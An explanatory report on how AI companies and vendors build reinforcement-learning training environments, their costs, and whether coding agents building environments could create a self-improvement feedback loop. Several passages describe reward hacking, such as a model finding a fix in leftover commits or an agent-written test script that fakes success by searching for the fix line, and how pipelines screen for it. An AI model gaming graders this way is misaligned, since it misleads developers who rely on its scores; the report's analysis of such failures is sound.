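# Can AI coding agents build their own training environments and so speed up AI progress?

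## What is a training environment, and who builds them?

A training environment is software in which an AI model practises a kind of work and receives a score for each try. It can be a copy of a code repository or an imitation of a shopping site or spreadsheet program. AI companies use these environments to train large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to finish jobs that take many steps. Building an environment is largely programming. Coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files, run commands and react to the results, already do a lot of programming. If they could also build good environments, they would help train their successors, and AI might improve faster.

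The training method is reinforcement learning (RL), which follows a stage called pre-training. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, which gives it broad knowledge but little practice at completing tasks. In RL, developers give the model a task, the model attempts it, and a grader scores the result. The model picks its words and commands partly at random, so 64 attempts at the same task will differ somewhat. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. RL requires a task and a reliable way of scoring it, but no demonstration of the right steps.

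The current wave of this training began with OpenAI's o1 model, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry analysis by Kourabi and Patel (2026), argues that OpenAI's gains over the next 18 months came only from RL and related late-stage training, because o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on the same underlying model, GPT-4o. Pre-training could draw on the whole internet, but RL has no equivalent stock of tasks, so developers must build most of them from scratch.

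They also need tasks of many kinds, because training on some tasks doesn't reliably improve performance on different ones (transfer). In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an executive at Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, said that some generalisation happens "but there are fundamental limitations". He also said that more than half of Scale's training work involved RL by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

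### Environment, task and grader

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business of building training environments for a early 2026 report by the research group Epoch AI, which is the most detailed public account of that business. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, plus everything that determines what those actions do, including the files, the settings and the state of a simulated application. A task adds a written instruction and a grader.

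One example of an environment is an imitation of the Airbnb website, with listings, prices and filters. The model receives a structured description of each page and replies with clicks and typed text. One task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a certain city on certain dates, and the grader compares the model's answer with the correct one. The same website can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains only one, because setting up a repository costs little.

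Graders vary more than environments do. A suite of tests is enough to grade a bug fix, but a slide deck has no correct answer, so someone has to write a rubric, a list of criteria that a judging model or a person applies. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a November 2026 investigation of the companies that sell environments, describes vendors hiring management consultants and professional designers to write these rubrics.

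People in the industry use these words loosely, and some say "environment" when they mean one task in one container. Developers use environments mainly for RL, but they also run them as benchmarks, or collect successful attempts and train a model to imitate them. An employee of one vendor estimated that demand for environments for RL is perhaps 10 to 20 times that for benchmarking.

### A coding task, step by step

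Suppose a library for handling dates crashes when a program asks for the day one year after 29 February 2024. A user reports the bug, and a developer fixes it and adds two tests that cover leap days.

To turn this history into a task, a builder takes the repository at the commit (a saved version of the code) just before the fix and puts it in a container. This is a sealed package that also holds an operating system and the right version of every supporting library. The container starts in the same state every time, so the problem is the same on every attempt. The model gets the bug report as its instruction, and the builder hides the developer's fix and the two new tests from it.

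The model reads the code, edits it, runs whatever it likes and eventually stops. The grader then runs two groups of tests:

- **Fail to pass.** The two leap-day tests failed on the old code and must now succeed.
- **Pass to pass.** The library's older tests, say 300 of them, succeeded before and must still succeed.

An attempt scores 1 if every test in both groups passes and 0 otherwise. The first group prevents a model from scoring 1 by doing nothing, and the second prevents it from scoring 1 if it handles leap days correctly but breaks other parts of the library.

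Before using the task, the builder should test the grader on the developer's own fix. Kourabi and Patel describe a published pipeline that keeps a candidate task only if at least one test fails before the fix, all the failing tests pass after it, and nothing that worked before breaks. This shows that the task has a solution the grader accepts, but not that the grader accepts every correct solution. For example, one year after 29 February could reasonably mean 28 February or 1 March. If the bug report doesn't specify which and the hidden tests require 28 February, a model that chose 1 March fails despite making a reasonable choice. The grader can also make the opposite error, because a model may earn the score without doing the work (reward hacking), for instance by finding the real fix in later commits that the builder forgot to remove.

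Tests also don't measure code quality. A researcher at a neolab (a newer, smaller AI developer) told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests while only some reflect good engineering judgement. Vendors have moved towards tasks that look more like a programmer's working day, with a code host, an issue tracker and an editor. Kourabi and Patel mention a version in which the model receives a Slack message halfway through requesting a change to the feature.

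### Why a task has to be the right difficulty

A perfectly built task can still teach a model nothing. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL algorithm for language models, shows why. The model attempts the same task many times, and the algorithm rates each attempt against the others in its group:

rating = (attempt's score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes 64 attempts and 2 succeed. The mean is 2/64, or 0.031, and the standard deviation is 0.174. Each success gets a rating of (1 − 0.031) ÷ 0.174, about +5.6. Each failure gets (0 − 0.031) ÷ 0.174, about −0.18. The algorithm therefore pushes the model strongly towards what the two successful attempts did and slightly away from what the other 62 did.

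If none of the 64 attempts succeed, every score equals the mean, so every rating is zero and the weights don't change. The same happens if all 64 succeed. In both cases, the developer has paid for 64 attempts without learning which approach works better.

This explains the pass rates (the share of attempts that the grader accepts) that buyers look for. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least about 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task with a true pass rate of 2% has about a 73% chance of producing at least one success in 64 attempts. At 0.5%, the chance falls to about 27%, so most groups of 64 attempts would be wasted.

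A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible. One founder's remedy was to have a person who hasn't seen the answer solve it first. Some tasks with a zero pass rate are still worth keeping. One interviewee suggested a mix of tasks at 0%, 5% and 30%, because the tasks at 0% become learnable once the model has improved on the others. The same interviewee suggested dropping a task at around 70%. Such a task still provides some training signal, since with 45 successes in 64 attempts, a success scores about +0.65 and a failure about −1.5, but the compute is presumably more useful on harder tasks.

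Environments become less useful as models improve, because pass rates on more of their tasks approach 100% and the developer needs harder ones. Jerry Wu runs Halluminate, a nine-person company that sells environments for financial work. He told Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, that the complexity of environments has to roughly double every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models. By complexity he means longer attempts, harder reasoning and more files. In one task from the company's August 2026 benchmark, the model had to mark up a contract document using a 160-file archive, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, while the terms of the deal kept changing. Wu's doubling time is a seller's estimate from one field, but any vendor whose customers' models keep improving will also need to build harder environments.

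### Who builds them

Several kinds of organisation build training environments. Start-ups that specialise in them are the most visible. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 in January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Mechanize, one of the better known, sells simulated software work such as building a feature or debugging an application. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which once sold mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. They offer staff, and can put many people on a project faster than an AI company could hire them.

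AI companies also build their own environments, which avoids paying a vendor's markup and keeps their training priorities private. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. Makers of ordinary business software know their own products' quirks better than any imitator. Barber and Denain think it likely that some partnerships between these firms and AI companies include work on environments or tasks, though they don't know the details.

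The large buyers acquire environments in different ways. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic worked with more than a dozen vendors and was often a new vendor's first customer, probably to turn environments into a cheap commodity. OpenAI used fewer vendors, spent more on data overall and was building an in-house team. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams did the buying.

The market has since grown and begun to consolidate. Wu told Shao that four of the top five US developers of closed models were paying customers. In mid-2026, Mercor agreed to buy Deeptune, which makes simulated workplaces and had raised $43 million four months earlier.

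### What they cost

Prices depend on how faithful the simulation is and how hard the tasks are. The published figures come from Barber and Denain, Kourabi and Patel, and the blogger andersonbcdefg's post *Don't build an RL environment startup*.

| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
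| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copies of Salesforce or Linear, an issue tracker | hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions | andersonbcdefg |
| Typical vendor contract, per quarter | six to seven figures | Barber and Denain |

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a buyer pays four to five times more to keep an environment from competitors, and ChinaTalk gives the same multiple as an upper limit in late 2026. By contrast, Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* advertises ready-made environments and repository tasks for licence, with delivery in weeks. ChinaTalk reports that vendors of coding tasks also spend heavily on companies' private repositories, because they make the tasks from the bugs and fixes recorded there.

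Newer reports give revenues instead of prices per task. According to Wu, Halluminate's annualised revenue had reached the mid-eight figures by October 2026. That would be several million dollars per employee, though the headcount excludes the finance professionals in its expert network. Reports that autumn also put American vendors' sales to Chinese AI companies at $500 million a year, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* points out that this figure covers data services in general, with no separate estimate for environments.

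A task's purchase price is meaningful only when compared with the cost of training on it. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay published by Mechanize, puts that cost at $2,400 per task. It assumes that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens (word fragments) at $15 per million, which comes to $7.50. It then multiplies this by 64 attempts, for $480, and by five uses of the task across research and production runs. Barber and Denain cite the $2,400 as a current estimate, but it was a projection for a year later. In Mechanize's experience, attempts in August 2025 averaged about 100,000 tokens, which would reduce the total to $480 per task. The $15 rate was the retail price of Grok 4, a commercial model. A developer's own compute costs less than that, unless the developer could have sold the same capacity to customers.

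Other guesses range widely. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suggested $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. A reader objected that this was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

Erdil and colleagues argued that a developer who is going to spend thousands of dollars of compute on a task would be foolish to save a few hundred on building it. They predicted that within a year buyers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task and turning away from cheap, automatically generated ones. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so the forecast should be treated with some caution. About halfway through that year, the usual range in Barber and Denain's interviews still topped out at $2,000. The argument also shows only that quality is worth paying for, not that it will stay expensive. Quality has to be expensive only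 while skilled people are the only ones who can supply it, and better coding agents might change that.

Even at these prices, environments are a small part of an AI company's budget. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the year from September 2025, while OpenAI was projected to spend around $19 billion on research compute in 2026. Agents that built environments for free would directly save a company relatively little. The larger benefit would be having more good tasks than the company can buy today at any price.

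### The bottleneck is quality control

Good tasks are scarce because checking them is slow. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the most important sign of quality was resistance to reward hacking, which one founder said takes "many many iterations" to achieve. Another founder called keeping quality up while producing more "the number one bottleneck". Managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them, and one vendor said this difficulty alone limited its revenue.

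Barber and Denain interviewed 18 anonymous sources, nine on calls and nine by text or email, but don't say how many worked for vendors and how many for buyers. Vendors have a reason to describe quality as rare and difficult. But researchers at neolabs, who buy environments, made the same complaint, so the quality bottleneck is one of the better supported findings. The price ranges are less well supported, because contracts are confidential and outsiders can't compare the quoted figures with what buyers paid. The preferred pass rates describe the habits of a few teams, although the arithmetic of GRPO independently supports them.

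People were already using AI for this work by early 2026, and the interviewees mostly mentioned it as a nuisance. A neolab researcher worried about how to make sure contractors were "not just using LLMs" to write their tasks. A researcher at an AI company complained that everyone was using AI to throw together buggy copies of websites, which had led to a large number of useless environments. But by November ChinaTalk was writing that once a vendor's slide-making environment has been on the market long enough, a developer might as well have OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra build one.

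## What feedback loop has been proposed?

If coding agents help to train their successors, each model could make the next one a better builder. Call today's model A and its successor B. The proposed loop has five links:

1. A, working as a coding agent, builds environments with tasks and graders.
2. The environments are sound enough to train on, so a high score usually means that an attempt really succeeded.
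3. Training on them makes B more capable than A.
4. B's new abilities include skill at building environments.
5. B starts the next round from this higher level and builds environments that can still teach its own successor something.

The loop stops if any link fails, but the failures look quite different.

If agents can't build them, progress depends on how many training environments people can make. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives computer use as an example in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). It's easy to check whether a model ordered the right item from a shop, but a developer can't send a thousand copies of the model through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would block them. The developer needs an imitation of the site, and people build those slowly. Patel expects computer use to improve a lot once agents can write faithful imitations, and he points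 out that rebuilding a complex application is also good coding practice. He doubts that anyone can simulate an election, a court case or a new business, because the results depend on the outside world and may take years to arrive.

Agents may not notice when the environments they build are flawed. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, the group's chief scientist, reports that agents do best on software projects where they can write tests and keep improving their work against them. He isn't sure that building environments is this kind of task, because it's hard to verify that an environment is reasonable. He also doesn't know how much damage it would do if a fairly large share of the environments were badly flawed.

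Training could also raise scores without making B much more useful. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this would happen to an AI company cut off from the rest of the economy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As evidence, Reed says that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repository bug fixes. That error rate is serious, but it implies that maintainers would accept the rest, and a model can learn from a grader that is often wrong.

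B might improve at most things without getting better at building environments. A model that practises on spreadsheets could become an excellent accountant and still write poor graders. Greenblatt thinks that models have bad judgement in many fields, that their judgement improves much more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks, and that it transfers poorly between fields. Deciding what a task should reward takes judgement, so developers may have to train models directly on building environments.

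Finally, B has to build harder environments than A did, because A's will be too easy for B's successor. If B is only slightly better than A at building environments, its successor may learn less from them than B learned from A's.

### Loop gain

The strength of the loop depends on how each improvement compares with the one before. Loop gain, or k, is the size of one round's improvement divided by the size of the last round's. Suppose the first round raises a model by 10 points on a scale of ability with no maximum. If k is 0.5, the next rounds add 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the total approaches 20. In general, if the first gain is g and k isn't exactly 1, the total after n rounds is

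total = g × (1 − kⁿ) ÷ (1 − k)

When k is below 1, this total approaches g ÷ (1 − k). When k is 1, every round adds g, and when k is above 1, every round adds more than the last.

| k | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 24.4 | 44.6 | 50 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 36.4 | 259.6 | no limit |

The value of k depends on several of the links. Suppose a 10-point gain in building skill produces environments that raise the next model's general ability by 8 points, and this raises its building skill by 6 points. Then k is 0.6. If the gain in general ability did not improve building skill, k would be 0, however much better the model became at everything else.

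With k at 0.5, agents would improve their successors, but by less each time, and the total gain would approach twice the first. The loop would also double any improvement from outside, such as more compute or a better idea from a human researcher. AI companies keep adding both, so progress would be faster than without the loop, but the loop wouldn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

The first few rounds may not reveal which kind of loop a developer has. After three rounds, the totals for k = 0.8 and k = 1.2 differ by only 12 points, and noisy measurements could hide much of that difference. The value of k could also fall as developers use up the easy improvements, or rise as agents take over more of the work.

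The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. A savings account that pays 2% a year has a k of 1.02 and grows slowly. A nuclear chain reaction with a smaller k can grow far faster, because each generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. A round of the environment loop includes building, checking and training, so faster building alone would shorten only part of it.

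Long before anyone trained language models this way, Yudkowsky (2013) raised a similar question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked what "returns on cognitive reinvestment" an AI would get from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He proposed that people on each side of the debate write down the return curves they assumed and check them against history.

### Greenblatt's argument against a sudden threshold

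In *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up* (3 September 2025), Greenblatt responded to the idea that agents would soon reach a critical level of ability, start building high-quality environments for themselves and cause a jump in AI progress.

He replied that developers would get much of the benefit gradually, because agents would be able to help people a lot with mediocre environments before they could build good ones mostly on their own. He saw no particular reason to expect a threshold, least of all within a year, and thought that ability was probably still years away.

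Greenblatt granted that the loop "could cause superexponential progress", in which the growth rate keeps rising. But he didn't expect this effect to show up much in overall AI progress, partly because he thought existing trends already reflected improvements in environments. If it did show up, he expected it to build slowly. He hadn't seen much evidence of it in the previous year, though he said it was hard to tell.

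The arithmetic of k mostly supports him. If gradual progress in coding moved k from 0.9 to 1.1, no single round would look like a sudden break. The total after ten rounds would be about 159 points instead of about 65. The change sounds like a threshold because the eventual total would go from 100 points to no limit.

Some readers of the post weren't convinced. One asked how the loop could make progress superexponential yet have little visible effect on it. This reader considered building environments a central part of AI research and estimated that data and environments together make up about a third of it, in which case automating them should have a noticeable effect. Another reader, on Redwood Research's own blog, wondered why such a plausible route to self-improvement didn't play a bigger part in the forecast.

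A programmer in the discussion described an apparent threshold for each codebase, where one model seemed to take agents from too unreliable to use to sometimes useful. If building environments works the same way, agents might take over repository tasks in one month and website copies in another. Each switch could be abrupt for the people doing that work, while the total work done by agents across all kinds of environment rose fairly smoothly.

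Greenblatt said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* that, by August 2026, AI companies were already using "huge amounts of AI labor" to build environments, and that models were pretty good at it when they had some idea of what to make. He attributed most of the improvement in environments since 2024 to this labor and to better knowledge of which environments to build. He thought hiring more human experts had mattered much less.

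Patel objected that Google was reportedly paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, so the industry must still value expert work. Greenblatt answered that AI companies spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replied that oil is also a small share of GDP, but the economy would stop without it. Patel is right that an input can be essential even when companies spend relatively little on it. But the price of Mechanize doesn't show how much the industry values expert work, since a buyer also gets the company's software and methods.

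### Nesov's proposal

Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI forecasts online, argues that language models learn deep skills only through reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, and that people still have to prepare the tasks for each new skill. He considers automating this preparation the most plausible near-term route to AI self-improvement.

His argument starts with the number of tasks a company could use. He estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $12 billion a year, so three months cost $3 billion. At $10 per million tokens, that buys 300 trillion tokens. If each attempt takes 20,000 tokens and the model makes 16 attempts per task, a task uses about 300,000 tokens, so the company could use a billion tasks. People couldn't write that many. Even at $200 each, the bottom of the usual price range, a billion tasks would cost $200 billion.

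This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are short. Mechanize's projection for difficult software work comes to 160 million tokens per task, more than 500 times Nesov's figure. At that length, Nesov's 300 trillion tokens would cover about 1.9 million tasks, which a company could buy for roughly $400 million to $4 billion. So developers would need automation to get enormous numbers of short tasks, but for long tasks it would mainly save money and time, and perhaps raise quality.

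Nesov also thinks automated task creation could stand in for learning on the job. Employees keep what they learn at work, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The model can use notes and earlier messages within a session, but Nesov doubts that this could ever teach it to play chess as well as the best humans. Instead, agents could turn puzzles from their work into RL tasks, and the developer could train the next version on them. He compares this to the human computers of the 17th century, who did by hand what a better algorithm would later do far more efficiently. The process would be wasteful, but AI labour is easy to scale up.

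One respondent questioned whether environment-building is a single skill, since an expert may find it easy to set up good tasks in their own field, but an agent that doesn't know the field can't tell which lessons are the right ones. Nesov answered that the agent needs only enough expertise to pose a problem, not to solve it. For example, someone reading a textbook notices points of confusion before being able to resolve them, and each could become a task. Training on those tasks would prepare the model to understand the next chapter and find new puzzles there.

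The other commenter found this plausible but expected compute to limit it, because models need far more practice than people do. It might also be more efficient for a model to hand work to another that already has the skill than to learn it. Capabilities could then grow quickly across a collection of specialised models without any one of them mastering everything.

Nesov's proposal is about training inside AI companies, and he thinks doing the same after release would be much harder. Dwarkesh Patel has imagined a version of training after release, which he calls "dreaming". At a user's command, a model would use a lot of compute to build a simulation of that user's work and practise in it. Patel calls the idea speculative because the world is much harder to simulate than a board game. Nesov doesn't treat his own proposal as a reason to expect human-level AI any sooner.

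### The comparison with self-play

Another reply to Nesov described automated task creation as much the same as self-play, in which an AI improves by competing against itself. The famous example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program. Amplify Partners' *Self play and autocurricula in the age of agents* explains that AlphaGo trained against slightly older versions of itself, so the difficulty rose automatically as it improved.

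AlphaGo never had to write or check a scoring program, because the rules of Go determine who has won. An agent that builds environments must get the scoring right as well as the difficulty. *Absolute Zero* (2025) handles the scoring by using only problems about code. One model proposes and solves the tasks, and a program checks its work by running code.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Build the Environment*, went further by having a model write whole environments. The model alternated between writing small Python programs that generate and grade puzzles, and solving puzzles from the programs that passed checks. In one kind of puzzle, the program picks some numbers, secretly adds up a few of them and asks for a set with the same total. For 3, 4, 8, 10 and 13 with a target of 21, one answer is 8 and 13. Finding an answer gets much harder as the list grows, but checking one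 takes only a little addition. A model can therefore write puzzles that it can't reliably solve, which lets it challenge a successor at least as capable as itself.

The system accepted a new environment only if the model solved some, but not all, of eight sample puzzles. Training this way, starting from ten example environments, raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model already good at reasoning, from 72.4 to 74.8. Training on a fixed public dataset or on fixed hand-made environments lowered the score. This is good evidence that a model can learn from environments it wrote itself, at least for puzzles with exact answers. Estimating k would require comparing successive gains.

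The gains from closed self-play with language models have tended to fade. *SPICE* attributes this to two problems: the model amplifies its own factual errors, and the copy that sets the questions has no information that the copy answering them lacks. *SPICE* instead lets the question-setter read documents that the other copy can't see, which raised scores by 8.9% in mathematics and 9.8% in general reasoning.

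### How the loop differs from full recursive self-improvement

The environment loop changes the tasks a model trains on. Full recursive self-improvement would also change the model's architecture, its training algorithms and the chips it runs on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for systems that can fully build their own successors. Nesov calls largely automated task creation "prosaic" self-improvement, because it could produce many new skills without changing the learning method.

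AI can also speed up its own development without building environments. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly alters programs and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve achieved a 23% speedup in a piece of code used to train Google's Gemini models. In late 2025, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* said that model-generated training data was already standard at leading developers, but that work on AI that redesigns its own architecture and code was still at an early stage.

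The environment loop could contribute to this wider process. Greenblatt told Dwarkesh Patel that developers can build environments out of small research problems, such as training a tiny language model on eight chips or finding a planted bug in a training program. Practice on these might make a model better at AI research in general. The gains from the two processes could also add up. If each point of improvement led to another 0.5 points through better environments and 0.6 through better algorithms, the combined k would be 1.1, even though either process would fade on its own.

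## How do coding agents turn existing software into training environments?

Programmers have already done much of the work of making coding tasks. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, holds millions of issues (bug reports and feature requests), and many link to the change that resolved them and the tests that came with it. The issue provides the instruction, the change provides a known solution, and the tests provide most of the grader, but there is no container in which the code will run. An old version of a project may need a particular compiler, dozens of libraries and a database, and its documentation may list only half of them. Agents can now do this installation work, though more than half of their attempts still fail a strict test.

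### From an issue to a task

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MEnvAgent*, describe a pipeline that works in ten programming languages. They began with 39,725 repositories and kept the 8,000 that were popular, active and written mostly in one language. They also collected 317,283 pairs of an issue and the change that resolved it, and kept 213,766. The issue had to be closed, and the change had to include both a fix and new tests while touching at most ten files and 1,000 lines. A language model then scored each issue out of 10 for clarity, taking off points for faults such as missing steps to reproduce the problem, or a request like "faster" with no way to check it. The pipeline dropped issues that scored below 5.

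For each pair it tries to build, the pipeline gives a language model several roles in turn. The model first reads the repository's files and summarises what the project needs. It then picks a starting container, such as one with Python 3.10 already installed, and writes an installation script and a second script that adds the developer's new tests and runs them. During installation, the model reads the output and corrects commands, for example when a package is missing or two versions conflict. If it can't finish, it makes a new plan.

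After a successful installation, the pipeline runs the tests on the code with the developer's fix applied. If they fail, usually the container lacks something or the test script is wrong. The model's diagnosis goes into the next plan. The model gets up to five rounds and three hours. Once the tests pass, the pipeline runs them on the code without the fix and keeps the environment only if they fail.

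Guo and colleagues tried this on 1,000 tasks, 100 in each language. The tests passed with the fix in 49.0% of cases, averaged over two models, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 38.4% of cases, the tests also failed without the fix, which made the environment usable. SWE-Factory, an earlier system, produced usable environments in 29.8% of cases with the same two models.

With Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate varied by language, from 61% for Python and Go to 37% for Java, 20% for C and 7% for C++. Python and Go have standard tools for fetching libraries, while many C++ projects use their own build systems. Of the C++ failures, 22% came from running out of memory during compilation, 20% from unusual build systems and 18% from heavy dependencies. Large repositories also failed more often than small ones. Unless developers rebalance the set, they will therefore train on too many small projects in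 languages such as Python and Go.

Model usage for these attempts cost an average of $0.07 to $0.57 per task, depending on the model and the language. With Gemini 3 Flash, a usable Python environment cost about $0.43 and a usable C++ environment about $8, counting failed attempts. These figures exclude machine time, which averaged roughly an hour per attempt.

### Why the developer's fix does most of the checking

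Running the same tests on two versions of the code has four possible results:

| Without the fix | With the fix | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | The environment works and the tests detect the bug |
| Pass | Pass | The code runs, but these tests don't detect the bug |
| Fail | Fail | The container lacks something, or the test script is wrong |
| Pass | Fail | The fix doesn't work in this container |

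Most installation mistakes affect both versions in the same way. If a library is missing, the leap-day tests from the earlier example fail with or without the fix. If the script runs no tests, both versions pass. The two runs differ only in the developer's change, so that change almost certainly explains any difference in their results.

A pipeline that checked only whether the tests pass with the fix would keep many useless tasks. In C++, Gemini 3 Flash got the tests to pass with the fix in 26% of cases, but in almost three-quarters of those the tests also passed without the fix, so a model could have earned full marks by doing nothing.

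This check also lets an agent build an environment around a bug that it couldn't fix itself, because someone else has already fixed the bug and the agent only has to get the code running. This is a big advantage for the feedback loop, because a model can prepare tasks for a successor that is better at programming. Shi and colleagues' puzzle-writing model had the same advantage, but it had to invent suitable problems, whereas here they come from the project's history.

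The check has a loophole because the agent writes the script that runs the tests. A script that only searched the code for a line from the developer's fix would fail before the fix and pass after it, without testing anything. Reflection, a developer of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), screens for such shortcuts. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using models as judges to check for test commands that fake success or replace real tests with superficial ones.

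### Reusing earlier builds

Two versions of the same project a few months apart usually need nearly the same libraries, so Guo and colleagues store every environment that works. When a new task arrives, the pipeline looks for a stored environment from the same version of the project. If there isn't one, it uses the closest newer one, because newer environments usually still support older code. It then runs the new task's tests in that environment and adds whatever is missing.

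In one case, the pipeline reused a container for Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices. The tests crashed because the container lacked `pyrainbird`, a library for garden sprinklers. The model saw how the original script installed the other packages and wrote a short script to add `pyrainbird`. The tests then ran, and the model didn't have to rebuild anything else.

Reuse raised the success rate as well as the speed. In a trial with ten tasks per Python repository, the share of tasks whose tests passed with the fix rose from 40.5% to 59.0%, and the average time fell from 71 minutes to 39. Using the stored containers without repairs gave 52%, so some of the benefit came from the repairs. With one task per repository, there was almost nothing to reuse, and the benefit disappeared. In a broader trial with five tasks per repository in all ten languages, the share rose from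 38.0% to 46.5% and the time fell by 19%.

Reusing work from a project's earlier tasks helps most once the project has several tasks, and it can't help with the first. It makes a large collection easier to extend, but new tasks from the same repository add less variety than tasks from a new repository.

### What AI companies have built this way

StepFun, a Chinese developer, has used agents to build many more environments than Guo and colleagues released. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), its report on the model of that name, describes 50,000 verified environments built from more than 15,000 repositories in over 20 languages, and reports that 40% of attempts to build an environment succeeded. If that rate held throughout, StepFun's agents made about 125,000 attempts.

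StepFun added two features to SWE-Factory. The first is a memory of past builds, which the agent sees as worked examples when it starts on a new repository. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, reuse the container from an earlier build. The second feature detects when an agent is stuck in a loop. StepFun also reports that practice at building environments improved the model's coding, and that practice at coding improved its environment building, as in an earlier system called DockSmith.

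Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University built more than 10,000 environments in nine languages for the model that they describe in *GLM-5* (2026).

Reflection's agents follow much the same steps as Guo and colleagues' pipeline, with methods from DockSmith and another system, SWE-Universe. They read the fix, the tests, the lists of required libraries and the project's automatic testing settings. They then write an installation script and a grader, and revise them until both work. Reflection runs the usual before-and-after check, then repeats it inside its training system, which has tighter limits on memory and time. Otherwise, a task that works on a builder's machine could fail every attempt in training for reasons unrelated to the model's answer.

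Reflection also discarded tasks with unclear instructions and tasks that a reference model solved reliably. It balanced the remaining tasks across languages and repositories, then added tasks from vendors and public collections, including the one that Guo and colleagues released. Reflection used the resulting pool in a four-week training run of more than 100 million attempts. *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't break down how much each source contributed to the final model, so it shows that agent-built environments are in serious use, but not how they compare with purchased ones.

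Reflection has another method that doesn't need a recorded bug. An agent studies a working repository, removes a substantial feature together with its tests, and writes an instruction to rebuild the feature. The deleted code becomes the known solution. The rest of the project must still pass its own tests after the removal, and the new task's hidden tests must fail without the feature and pass once the original code is restored. An agent can make several such tasks from one repository, and they can involve larger changes than a typical bug fix. They need extra checks because a copy of the deleted code left anywhere in the container would reveal the solution.

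Some evidence suggests that models can learn from environments made this way. Guo and colleagues built 3,005 tasks from 942 repositories and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt them. They then trained weaker models to imitate 3,872 of its successful attempts. One of these models, GLM-4.5-Air, improved from 58.0% to 62.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python bug fixes. The graders were evidently good enough to pick out useful examples. But the weaker models were imitating a stronger one, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have learned from their own attempts through RL.

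### What a specialised scaffold adds

A scaffold is the program around a language model that controls what input the model gets, which tools it can use and when it stops. *EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a scaffold made for building environments does better than a general coding agent running on the same model.

They used 54 repositories, of which 21 contained the code behind published research and 33 were widely used programs such as the web library Axios. Their scaffold, EnvAgent, uses ordinary scripts for the predictable work. These create the working folder, run the container, save the logs and check whether the build has succeeded. The language model does the work that needs interpretation. It scans the repository, checks the hardware, makes a plan and writes the container file (the instructions that Docker, a widely used container program, follows to build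 a container). If a build fails, the model summarises the error and revises the file.

The comparison agents were OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, each with two models:

| Model | General agent: containers that ran | EnvAgent: containers that ran |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21 of 54 | 48 of 54 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28 of 54 | 36 of 54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25 of 54 | 49 of 54 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 20 of 54 | 41 of 54 |
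| Average | 23.5 | 43.5 |

A container that starts may still lack something important, so Cheng and colleagues also wrote a checklist by hand for each repository, with 2,108 checks in total. A check might confirm that a file exists, that a tool has the right version or that a build command works. Among the containers that ran, those built by EnvAgent passed about 77% of the weighted checks on average, compared with about 56% for those built by the general agents.

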